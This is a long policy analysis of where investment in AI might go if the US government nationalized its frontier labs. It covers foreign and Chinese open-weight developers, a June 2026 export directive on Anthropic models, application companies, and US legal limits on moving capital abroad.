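|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | €3 billion round, September 2026 | 200 megawatts planned by 2027 | Behind the leading US and Chinese labs |
| Cohere (Canada) | $500 million round, August 2025 | Mostly rented | Smaller models for business use |
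| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | More than $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts planned | Arabic-language models |
| G42 and other Emirati investors | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | A campus of 5 gigawatts planned | Open-weight models such as Falcon, behind the leaders |
| Japan | Public subsidies and corporate money | Spread over several developers | Domestic models as a fallback |
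| South Korea | Public subsidies and corporate money | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips planned | Official target of 95 percent of leading models' performance |

Most of the Gulf figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of how far countries can escape dependence on American AI. They conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently. The top fifty models in an index they cite all come from those two countries, which also control about 90 percent of the computing power.

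Cohere, a Toronto company, has mostly stayed out of the race to build frontier models. It sells models that a business can run on a few chips behind its own firewall. It could use more money, but it would have to become a different kind of company to use tens of billions.

The Gulf projects can absorb much larger sums because they are mainly construction projects. G42's best-known project is Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which it is building for OpenAI and the American software company Oracle to operate. If the US government took over OpenAI, G42 would be in the same position as SoftBank in Ohio, with either the government as its tenant or no tenant. A large data center also needs a frontier lab to produce a frontier model, and HUMAIN has begun to look for partners that could fill that role. In August, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN worth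 hundreds of millions of euros. The two companies plan to develop Arabic-language frontier models, and Mistral may use HUMAIN's data centers.

Japan supports several smaller developers. The government subsidizes their computing, SoftBank trains Japanese-language models, and the Tokyo startup Sakana AI raised about $135 million in November 2025. South Korea has been more ambitious. In August 2025 its government picked five teams to compete to build national models, and that October Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. The government and four large corporate groups were to share the chips, with the largest allocation about 60,000, and many would go into factories and robots. By comparison, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 complex alone holds about 550,000 AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

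The official Korean target is also less demanding than it sounds. When several leading models score close to the maximum on a test, another model can reach 95 percent of their score and still be a year behind them on work the test does not cover.

### How much more they could spend

A company like Mistral could now pay for a single frontier training run, even though the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 on a trend that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. But to reach the frontier, it would also need money for the failed experiments before the run, the machines that serve customers afterwards, and the next run, which will cost more.

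A cluster of 100,000 chips is estimated to cost $3 billion to $5 billion and draw 130 to 180 megawatts. Mistral's entire September round would buy about one. A complete data center costs close to $40 billion per gigawatt, so Mistral's target of 200 megawatts would cost about $8 billion. According to Sifted's *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say* (2026), the new round would bring Mistral's total fundraising, including debt, to €6.5 billion, or about $7.6 billion. Mistral could therefore use several billion dollars more.

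Beyond that, additional capital would run into limits that money removes slowly. In Europe, the hardest is probably power, mainly because of the wait for a grid connection. Chips lose most of their value during a three-year wait, which is a much larger loss than the added cost of European electricity. Industrial power there costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. A 150-megawatt cluster running all year uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, so if American power costs $80 per megawatt-hour, paying double adds about $105 million a year, or a few percent of what the chips cost.

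The European Union wants to add capacity with public help. Its InvestAI program aims for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, so together they would be somewhat smaller than Colossus 2. The chips would still come from abroad, and their delivery can depend on an American export licence.

Researchers are scarce everywhere. Mistral and Cohere each employed a few hundred people in 2025, when OpenAI employed several thousand. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and the people who have run a very large training project work at a small number of companies. If every foreign lab doubled its offers to the same few hundred people, the labs as a group would pay more for the same number of researchers.

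A takeover might loosen this limit more than the others. A government lab would probably require security clearances, which many foreign nationals could not get, and compensation would leave some senior staff with enough cash to go wherever they liked. Mistral's history suggests that a small group leaving a leading lab can build a serious company within three years, though it may still be behind at that point.

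Investors also cannot supply customers. Mistral has more than 125 enterprise customers, and to earn back $30 billion of investment it would need many times its current revenue. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) quotes the head of the German digital industry association, who wants governments to act as "anchor" customers. It also quotes the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which lists stronger demand from European businesses among four things the continent lacks. If a nationalized American lab stopped selling abroad, it would immediately create some of this demand. If a tenth of Anthropic's $81 billion of revenue moved to Mistral, Mistral would have about nine times the revenue it expected for 2026. But Chinese open-weight developers would compete for the same customers.

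When money arrives faster than chips, power and people, much of it only raises the share price. Mistral sold about a seventh of itself for its €3 billion. If American investors had valued the existing company at twice as much, Mistral could have raised the same €3 billion by selling about a thirteenth. Its founders and earlier backers would have been much better off, but the company would have had no more to spend on chips. It could have sold more shares at the higher price, but founders usually don't like to give up ownership for cash they can't use.

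There is some evidence of this already. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025 and at more than €21 billion a year later. About €3 billion of the increase was new cash, and over €6 billion was a higher price for what Mistral already had. Some of that higher price surely reflects growth, since revenue rose too.

Foreign developers might be able to use $46 billion in the first year, less than a sixth of the $300 billion. Mistral might manage $14 billion, four times its September round, if most of it went to sites that already had power. A dozen smaller labs might use $1 billion each, and Gulf developers might spend $20 billion to bring forward half a gigawatt of capacity. These figures are guesses, and the Gulf estimate assumes that the chips arrive. The total would rise as builders finished more sites. If Mistral could triple its spending every year, that spending would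 match the size of Anthropic's May round in a little under three years.

Whether a foreign lab would then be at the frontier depends on what happened in America meanwhile. The cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, so a lab that triples its spending each year falls slightly further behind. But the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate, and may now be falling faster. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. That model would be closer to the best available if a government-run American lab slowed down.

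### Whether a takeover would make foreign governments try harder

Governments can work on power and staff shortages for years if they are motivated enough. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an American state project would give them that motivation. He proposes leaving the labs in private hands and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares, including governments that the United States regards as rivals.

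His argument starts from the fear that the US government might refuse to sell the most capable AI abroad, for military or economic reasons, which gives any country with enough money a reason to build its own. Owning shares does not remove that fear, but it is a partial consolation because it gives foreigners some of the profits and votes, and gives influential people in those countries a personal interest in the American company's success. Nationalization would leave the fear in place while excluding from ownership 95.8 percent of the world's population and the countries that produce about three-quarters of the world's output.

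Losing its shares in American labs could lead a country to build its own AI, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a domestic AI project costs $40 billion, and a country values independence from American AI at $30 billion. If it owns no AI shares, it might value the project's possible profits at another $15 billion because it has no other source of AI profits. The total is $45 billion, so it builds. If it already owns part of the American labs, a second source of AI profits might be worth only $5 billion to it, which brings the total to $35 billion, and it doesn't build. A country that values independence at $60 billion builds whether or not it owns shares.

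Several countries look like the second kind. Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and Japan's SoftBank have all invested in American labs while paying for models of their own. South Korea is perhaps the clearest example, because a single company does both. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, and two years later led one of the five teams in the national competition.

These cases are consistent with Bostrom's argument, which concedes that heavily invested states may build anyway and claims only that shares might reduce the urgency or scale of their projects "at the margins." Abu Dhabi might have spent more on Falcon if it had owned no part of OpenAI. Nobody can check this, because no state has lost such a stake. But the cases suggest that the effect is small for the countries with the most money, whose decisions matter most here.

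The argument also leaves out how the ties that come with a stake in an American lab can help a country build its own industry. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for the Abu Dhabi campus. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A takeover could give these governments more reason to build their own industries while making it harder for them to do so.

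Satellite navigation offers some support for Bostrom. The US government owns GPS, foreigners cannot buy a share of it, and until 2000 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Europe, Russia and China all paid for their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with the United States. But its system, Galileo, offered its first services only in December 2016. That delay did Europe relatively little harm because a navigation satellite stays useful for over a decade, whereas an AI lab that was sixteen years late would have nothing to sell.

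### The June 2026 directive

Foreigners briefly lost access to some American AI in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in Lawfare that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

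The government was worried about a technique for bypassing the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could also do. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had found the technique and taken it to the White House.

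On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. On July 1, after 19 days without access, foreign customers got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

European politicians reacted within days. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) collected similar statements from Britain, Finland and Germany, including a German proposal to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. On June 15 the French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), called for European frontier research, an effort to attract engineers from abroad, and enough computing power for European developers. It also warned against letting all the computing power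 go to American companies.

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that closing a capability gap of a few percentage points might not be worth the cost, and that Europe could do better with smaller models. That approach would need far less displaced American capital.

On June 3, nine days before the directive, the European Commission published a package in which it foresaw €422 billion of investment in chips, data centers, cloud services and AI over the next decade. The Commission had not settled where the money would come from, and the cutoff did not change that, though it gave the package's supporters a much better argument. Its draft rules would apply a strong European standard to only about a tenth of cloud contracts.

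### Mistral's round before and after June 12

Mistral closed its €3 billion round less than three months after the directive, and its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that politics can affect access to AI and that Europe needs its own provider. At first glance, the timing and his comments suggest that the round was a direct result of the directive.

But Mistral was already negotiating nearly the same deal before the directive arrived. Bloomberg reported on June 12 that it was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion. The Next Web's account of that report is timestamped 13:52. Even if that is Pacific time, the latest plausible reading, the account appeared about half an hour before Anthropic received the directive. On July 22, after the cutoff had ended, *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave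 a valuation of around €20 billion.

The final valuation, a little over €21 billion, was perhaps 5 percent higher than the €20 billion in the June report, and the amount raised was the same. The June report had already said that strong demand might push up the valuation. It did not specify whether the €20 billion included the new money. If the new money was excluded, the final valuation was lower than the reported one.

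The directive may still have helped Mistral. The talks were at an early stage on June 12, and without the cutoff some investors might have dropped out or insisted on a lower price. Samsung, Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund all invested in Mistral for the first time. The Microsoft and HUMAIN agreements also came after June, although nothing in their published terms ties them to the directive. At most, the directive probably helped Mistral complete a deal it had already outlined, and added perhaps a billion euros to its valuation.

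Anthropic's stock market debut is harder to reconcile with a flight of capital. By November 12, exactly five months after the directive, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Orders eventually reached nearly $500 billion for $81 billion of stock. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, notes that these orders are not binding and that investors pad them because they expect to receive only part of what they ask for. If only a fifth of the orders were serious, they still came to nearly $100 billion, about 28 times Mistral's round. Europeans had lost the use of Anthropic's Fable in June, but Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that European investors could still take part in the offering.

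Customers and investors had different reasons to worry. Losing a model for 19 days is a serious problem for a hospital, and European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, according to an article from CEPA, a think tank in Washington. For investors, the damage was limited to some of the company's sales over those 19 days. By November the models were back and revenue was growing fast, so investors could reasonably treat the episode as an expensive nuisance.

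The June episode is weak evidence about where shareholders' money would go after a takeover, because nobody lost shares or received compensation to reinvest. Investors who disliked the treatment of Anthropic could still buy into OpenAI or Google, which the directive did not touch. The episode also tested only half of Bostrom's argument. Foreigners lost access to a product but kept their ownership, whereas nationalization would take their shares and might still let them buy the product.

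The episode is better evidence about how governments would respond. They began demanding European alternatives within three days, even though an ally had imposed the cutoff and it covered only two models. They would very likely demand more after a permanent takeover, and some would offer public money to private investors who invested alongside them.

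## Open-weight developers and application companies

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, raised $3.5 billion, about as much as Mistral raised two months later. The round valued Moonshot at $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, came close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and anyone could download it about ten days after the launch. Investors who lost their shares in an American lab could back a company like Moonshot, or they could back application companies, which would have to use whatever models they could still get.

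### How a company earns money from a model it gives away

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that a fully open-source developer publishes its code and training data along with the weights. An open-weight developer can withhold the training data, so other companies can run its model but would struggle to rebuild it from scratch.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of expensive hardware, so many customers would rather pay Moonshot to run it for them. Moonshot charges about $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) customers send and $15 per million the model writes. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that such paid access already provided over 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue before K3. In mid-June, Moonshot's total revenue was running at just over $300 million a year.

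Cloud companies can sell the same service. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* counted at least ten that offered K3, many on their own chips. Normally these hosts would undercut one another until the price barely covered the cost of computing, and the developer would get nothing from their sales.

Moonshot wrote the K3 licence to prevent that. The licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026). Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Those talks were at an early stage in August, but some smaller cloud providers had already signed similar deals.

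At a 30 percent royalty, a host that sells $100 of K3 services pays Moonshot $30 and covers computing out of the other $70, which leaves less room to cut prices. Most of the seven hosts Willison found on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, charged the same $3 as Moonshot. 腾讯科技 noticed the same pattern but found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price.

Hosts would have to sell a lot of Moonshot's models for royalties to satisfy an investor. Suppose an investor buys in at $50 billion, the valuation Moonshot sought for its next round, and wants 15 percent a year. Moonshot must then be worth about $100 billion in five years, which takes $5 billion of yearly profit if shareholders pay 20 times profit. With $3 billion a year in training and staff costs, it must collect $8 billion in royalties, so hosts must sell almost $27 billion of its models every year. The market is big enough, since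 Anthropic's annualized revenue in October was three times that. But *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) calls open-weight AI "a hard way to make money," and Moonshot would have to win a large part of the market with a product that many companies can run without paying.

Some developers can accept that because they sell something else. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and rents out the computing to run them. Nvidia also publishes models and sells chips that can run them. An investor can buy shares in either company, but would mostly be investing in Alibaba's online shopping or Nvidia's chip sales. Alibaba apparently wants to charge for models directly as well. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026) cites an August Reuters report that Alibaba was preparing a licence for Qwen3.8 Max under which large commercial users would share their revenue with the company.

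Governments can also cover the losses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found in a November report that leading Chinese developers lose a lot of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, invested in Moonshot in May. Private investors benefit from the cheap computing, but they could wait a long time for a return if a state shareholder prefers low prices and foreign users to profits.

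### What the Chinese developers could do with more money

The Chinese open-weight labs are worth much less than the American leaders. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives September values of about $74 billion for DeepSeek, $66 billion for Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and $50 billion for Moonshot. Together, the three are worth about an eighth of Anthropic's value at its offer price. These values change quickly. Z.AI was worth $80 billion in June, according to Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026).

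Moonshot is small but expensive relative to its revenue. In late June investors were valuing it at $31.5 billion before new money, or about 105 times its annual revenue, compared with 24 times for Mistral and 18 times for Anthropic. K3 has surely raised Moonshot's revenue since then, but investors were clearly paying for future growth.

Investors may have been impressed by how little Moonshot had spent. It raised about $5.5 billion between May and July, a twelfth of what Anthropic raised in May alone. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, credits public engineering techniques for results like this. For example, DeepSeek built a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Grogan also cites a training cost of under $6 million for a DeepSeek model, but that figure covers only a final training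 run, not the research and failed experiments before it.

The House committees give another explanation. Citing federal investigations, they accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train on them. If this is even partly true, a government lab that closed its models to the public would send these developers customers but also cut off a cheap source of training data. They would then have to do more of the research themselves, and their costs would rise just as new investors arrived.

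They would also need chips. TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users on July 19, two days after it released K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that open weights relieve some of this pressure because other companies run the model on computing they have already paid for, but the developer still needs chips to train its next model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that new American limits on advanced computing, which reach some machines outside China, could stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more and delay Z.AI's next model into 2027. American labs are also restricting access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

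Western finance has been easier to get than Western chips. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were helping with Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing, which could raise $3 billion to $5 billion. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that export controls targeted chips but not capital, though separate American rules limit investment in China. Even if American investors bought the whole offering, they would use less than 2 percent of the $300 billion a year they might have to redirect.

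An investor who left the United States for fear of expropriation might not feel safe in China either. Moonshot had to move its legal home from an offshore structure to mainland China before it could list. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which would cut off the foreign royalties Moonshot is now trying to collect. The Cairo Review lists foreign ownership structures among the factors that could lead Beijing to impose harsher control on its labs.

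### Whether American control drives users to open models

The Cairo Review essay argues that every increase in Washington's leverage over U.S. labs makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. It argues that the effect is stronger when officials make decisions through a process outsiders cannot follow, as they did with the June order against Anthropic.

The reasoning is sound for a foreign buyer that can run a model itself, but Chinese models were already popular before June. *Two Loops*, which the Commission published in March, found that cheap Chinese models dominated the usage rankings on OpenRouter and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. These rankings leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they exaggerate the Chinese share of the market. Still, price evidently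 attracted many users before Washington gave them another reason to choose Chinese models. The House committees similarly found that American companies were choosing Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance.

Moonshot's fundraising gives a rough test of whether investors reacted to the June order. Dina reported that on June 8, four days before the order, Moonshot was seeking $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation. By the end of the month the valuation was $31.5 billion before new money, and the round closed at that price in July. The increase was about 5 percent, similar to Mistral's. The round also grew to $3.5 billion, but the release of K3 before it closed is a better explanation for that than the order.

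The essay is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that it was small. A takeover that permanently ended foreign access would have a much stronger effect, and buyers' fear of Washington might then matter more than price. Chinese open models would free those buyers from dependence on Washington but leave them partly dependent on Beijing. A bank could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but if Beijing blocked the next version, the bank's software would fall further behind every month.

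A large increase in users could also bring investors little revenue. Airbnb and DoorDash both run Chinese models, and neither has paid a Chinese developer.

### The House chairmen's report

The evidence on Airbnb and DoorDash comes from a report that the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and its use of the Moonshot model became public only when an outside developer recognized it.

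Such customers might be worth little to a developer. As a rough calculation, suppose each Airbnb summary uses 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At K3's prices, which are probably higher than Airbnb's actual costs, 250,000 summaries a day would cost about $1.8 million a year. If a cloud company hosted the model and paid a 30 percent royalty, the developer would get a little over $500,000 a year. But Airbnb runs the models itself, so the developer gets nothing.

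The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. However, Chinese models can be harder to identify than Huawei's equipment, which carried the company's name, and Cursor's customers had no easy way to find out what Composer 2 contained.

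Of the report's 12 recommendations, the most important here would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairmen also want suppliers to disclose which models their products contain. These are proposals, not law, and *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the committees do not accuse the three companies of breaking any law. Airbnb could presumably keep using Chinese models.

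Royalties would make a stricter ban easier to enforce. A Chinese developer that only publishes model files has few assets or contracts in the United States, but one that signs agreements with American clouds comes within reach of American courts and regulators. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* sums this up as "With revenue comes regulability." If officials prohibited such agreements, large American hosts could not lawfully sell K3, because its licence requires them to sign one. The agreements might make Moonshot profitable, but Washington could then cut off part of that profit.

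### American open-weight developers

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also considers whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they want a national effort to build one. Meta and OpenAI have both published open-weight models, but neither depends on them for its income. Reflection AI, an American startup that moved from coding agents to open-weight models, raised $2 billion in October 2025, less than Moonshot raised in a single round in July 2026.

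If the government took over the frontier labs but allowed private rivals, companies like Reflection might be able to use the money most easily. They could buy American chips without an export licence, hire staff who did not want to work for the government, and rent any data centers that the nationalized labs no longer needed. A European lab would have to wait years for some of this.

The reason for the takeover could hold back open-weight developers, though. In September, according to the House committees, an American lab reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at roughly the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars. A government that seized Anthropic because it feared these abilities would be unlikely to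 let a startup release a model that had them. American open-weight developers might have to stay well behind the frontier, where they would compete with free Chinese models.

If the government took over the labs for other reasons, it might give away the weights of the best American models. Schneier and Sanders suggest that publicly owned models could become open. This would benefit users, but private developers would have to compete with a free product that taxpayers had funded.

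### Application companies if the labs keep selling access

Application companies buy access to models from developers they often compete with for customers. Cursor, for example, uses models from labs that also sell coding tools. After a takeover, much would depend on whether the government kept selling access.

Schneier and Sanders want a public utility that would charge regulated fees and use them to help fund new infrastructure. Prices could go up or down, depending on how regulators balanced those aims. The example below is a company that sells $100 million of software a year and spends $40 million of that on models. In the last column, the labs stop selling and the company switches to an open-weight model. It loses a fifth of its sales, uses a fifth fewer tokens and pays half as much per token, but spends another $10 million adapting and running the new model.

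| Millions of dollars a year | Before the takeover | Model prices fall by a quarter | Model prices rise by a quarter | Labs stop selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Models | 40 | 30 | 50 | 16 |
| Other costs | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Profit | 15 | 25 | 5 | 9 |

A 25% change in model prices would move the application company's profit by two-thirds in the opposite direction. The gain from a price cut would probably not last, because competitors would get the same discount and pass it on to customers. A price increase would reduce profit until companies raised their own prices to cover it. Investors would care more about whether the company could rely on its supplier than about model prices.

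A government lab could change its prices after an election or reserve its computers for the military in a crisis. It could also cut off foreign customers, as Washington did in June, so an application company in Paris would be at greater risk than one in Chicago. The government would also regulate the industry and be a major customer for many companies. A company that relied on it for models, permits and sales would have little leverage in a dispute over any of them. Investors might accept this if profits were high, but they would pay less for those profits than if several private labs were competing for the company's business.

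Application companies could also benefit, because they would lose some of their strongest competitors if a public utility left consumer products and coding tools to private companies, as it might.

### Application companies if the labs stop selling access

If the government kept the best models for itself, application companies would have to find new suppliers quickly. Google could supply them if the government had not nationalized it, and with two big competitors gone, it could charge more. Otherwise they would turn to open-weight models, as some already do. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, which now looks like protection against losing access to closed models.

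In the table, this case is better for profit than a price rise, even though the company loses a fifth of its customers, because it saves so much on models. It might keep those customers, since its competitors would have lost the same models and ChatGPT might no longer be a competitor. But the first year could be much worse than the table shows. A company that took six months to replace its main model, as DoorDash expects for one of its own, might lose customers before the savings began.

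Companies that sell to the government would be in the worst position. Under the House chairmen's proposals, they could not use Chinese models for federal work. If the nationalized labs had also stopped selling, and no American open-weight model was good enough, these companies would have no model to build on unless the government made an exception for its own suppliers. Most would probably get one, but their investors would be relying on an official's permission.

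Nationalization would hardly affect companies that do not need the best model. Software that sorts invoices or summarizes phone calls can run on last year's model, and a takeover might make such companies relatively more attractive to investors.

### How much money applications attract

Grogan argues that investment was already moving from model developers to applications by March 2026, because free models had reached the frontier and training a model no longer protected a company from competition. Since then investors have mostly done the opposite. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $237 billion in private rounds in 2026, including Anthropic's $30 billion in February, and Anthropic's stock offering later added another $81 billion. Anysphere raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion. That was a very large round for an application company, but it was only about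 1% of what the three labs raised privately.

Grogan's prediction might still come true after a takeover, since investors who wanted AI shares could no longer buy the labs. But application companies would have trouble using that much money well. They do not need to build data centers, and a company with a good product and 200 staff cannot sensibly hire 20,000 more in a year. It could buy competitors, which would pass the money to those companies' shareholders, or it could sell its product below cost to gain users, which would spend much of the money on computing.

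### What the money buys

A lab spends money on training a model and then on running it each time somebody uses it. Application companies mostly pay for the cost of running models, but some of that money still reaches training because a lab can put the revenue toward its next model. The table shows where $1 billion from investors would go at each kind of company, using guesses for all the shares. It assumes that a leading lab spends 40 percent of new money on training and experiments, that an open-weight developer spends 50 percent on them (because other companies run many of its models), and that an application company spends 30 percent on access to models. It also assumes that a lab puts a third of its revenue into training and an open-weight developer puts in half of its royalties.

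| Where $1 billion goes | Money that reaches training |
|---|---|
| Leading lab | $400 million |
| Open-weight developer | $500 million |
| Application company that buys from a private lab | $100 million |
| Application company that uses a hosted model with a 30 percent royalty | $45 million |
| Application company that runs free weights itself | $0 |

The open-weight developer comes out ahead of the leading lab here, but its money may buy less. If export controls force it to pay 50 percent more for the same computing, its $500 million buys only what about $333 million would have bought otherwise. Much of its work would also repeat what the leaders had already done, improving the best free model without advancing the frontier. Grogan points out, however, that labs whose investors also sell them computing have little reason to save on it, while an ordinary venture investor would press them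 to. A dollar from a venture fund might therefore go further than a dollar from Amazon, whichever lab received it.

If an application company bought from a nationalized lab, Congress or a regulator would decide how much of the company's payment went to training. Schneier and Sanders want to limit training according to its cost and public benefit, so the share could be lower than under private owners. The payment would still help keep the data centers running, and operators can use many of the same chips for training if somebody later pays for it.

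## Legal limits on moving money and chips out of US reach

An investor who lost shares in an American lab and wanted to back Mistral or Moonshot instead would have to get the money out of the United States, invest it lawfully, and rely on the new company to buy chips with it. Different laws apply at each step. Investors can easily complete the first two steps in Europe today, as American funds did when they joined Mistral's funding round in September. Washington has the most control over the third, because advanced AI chips depend on American technology even when they are made in Taiwan.

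### Getting the money out

The United States normally lets people send money abroad freely. A president can restrict this under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. *International Emergency Economic Powers*, in the United States Code, requires the president to first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then stop currency deals and bank transfers, and freeze property in which a foreign country or one of its citizens has an interest. Frozen property still belongs to its owner, who cannot sell or use it. IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part or helped.

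Because the law depends on a foreign interest, it treats American and foreign investors differently. If a California pension fund received compensation for its Anthropic shares and bought US government bonds from an American bank, the president would have no foreign interest to act on. A transfer to Paris to buy Mistral shares would create one. MGX's compensation would belong to a foreign state from the start, so the president could freeze it in an American bank before MGX decided what to do with it. The president could also freeze SoftBank's compensation, and SoftBank has far more property in the United States to lose. Foreign investors may have fewer reasons than American ones to keep their money in the United States, but the president can more easily stop them from moving it while it is still there.

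An investor who defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so sending $1 billion to a forbidden lab could cost another $2 billion. A deliberate violation can also bring up to 20 years in prison. Large investors and their banks would almost certainly obey.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the US Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs, partly because tariffs raise revenue and the law's long list of powers does not mention that. A ban on investing in foreign labs would be easier to defend, since the list does include the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But three of the justices also wrote that a president needs clear permission from Congress for a power of such economic importance, even in an emergency. Investors could use that argument against a ban on all AI investment abroad. They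 could also argue that there was no foreign threat, because the government's own takeover had driven the money abroad, though courts have usually let the president judge whether such a threat exists.

No such ban exists for labs in friendly countries. If a president imposed one and froze the money the government had paid to buy out MGX, every other foreign state with money in American banks would have a reason to move some of it.

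### American rules on investing in Chinese AI

In August 2023, President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to order rules on US investment in China. The rules took effect in January 2025, and that December Congress wrote much of the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the old rules stay in force until the Treasury issues new ones, which it must do by March 13, 2027.

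Under current rules, Americans may not invest in a Chinese AI developer whose system has certain military or surveillance uses, or took more than a set amount of computing to train, generally 10^25 operations. A model close to the frontier would probably exceed that limit. Americans may invest in Chinese developers of some less powerful systems if they notify the Treasury.

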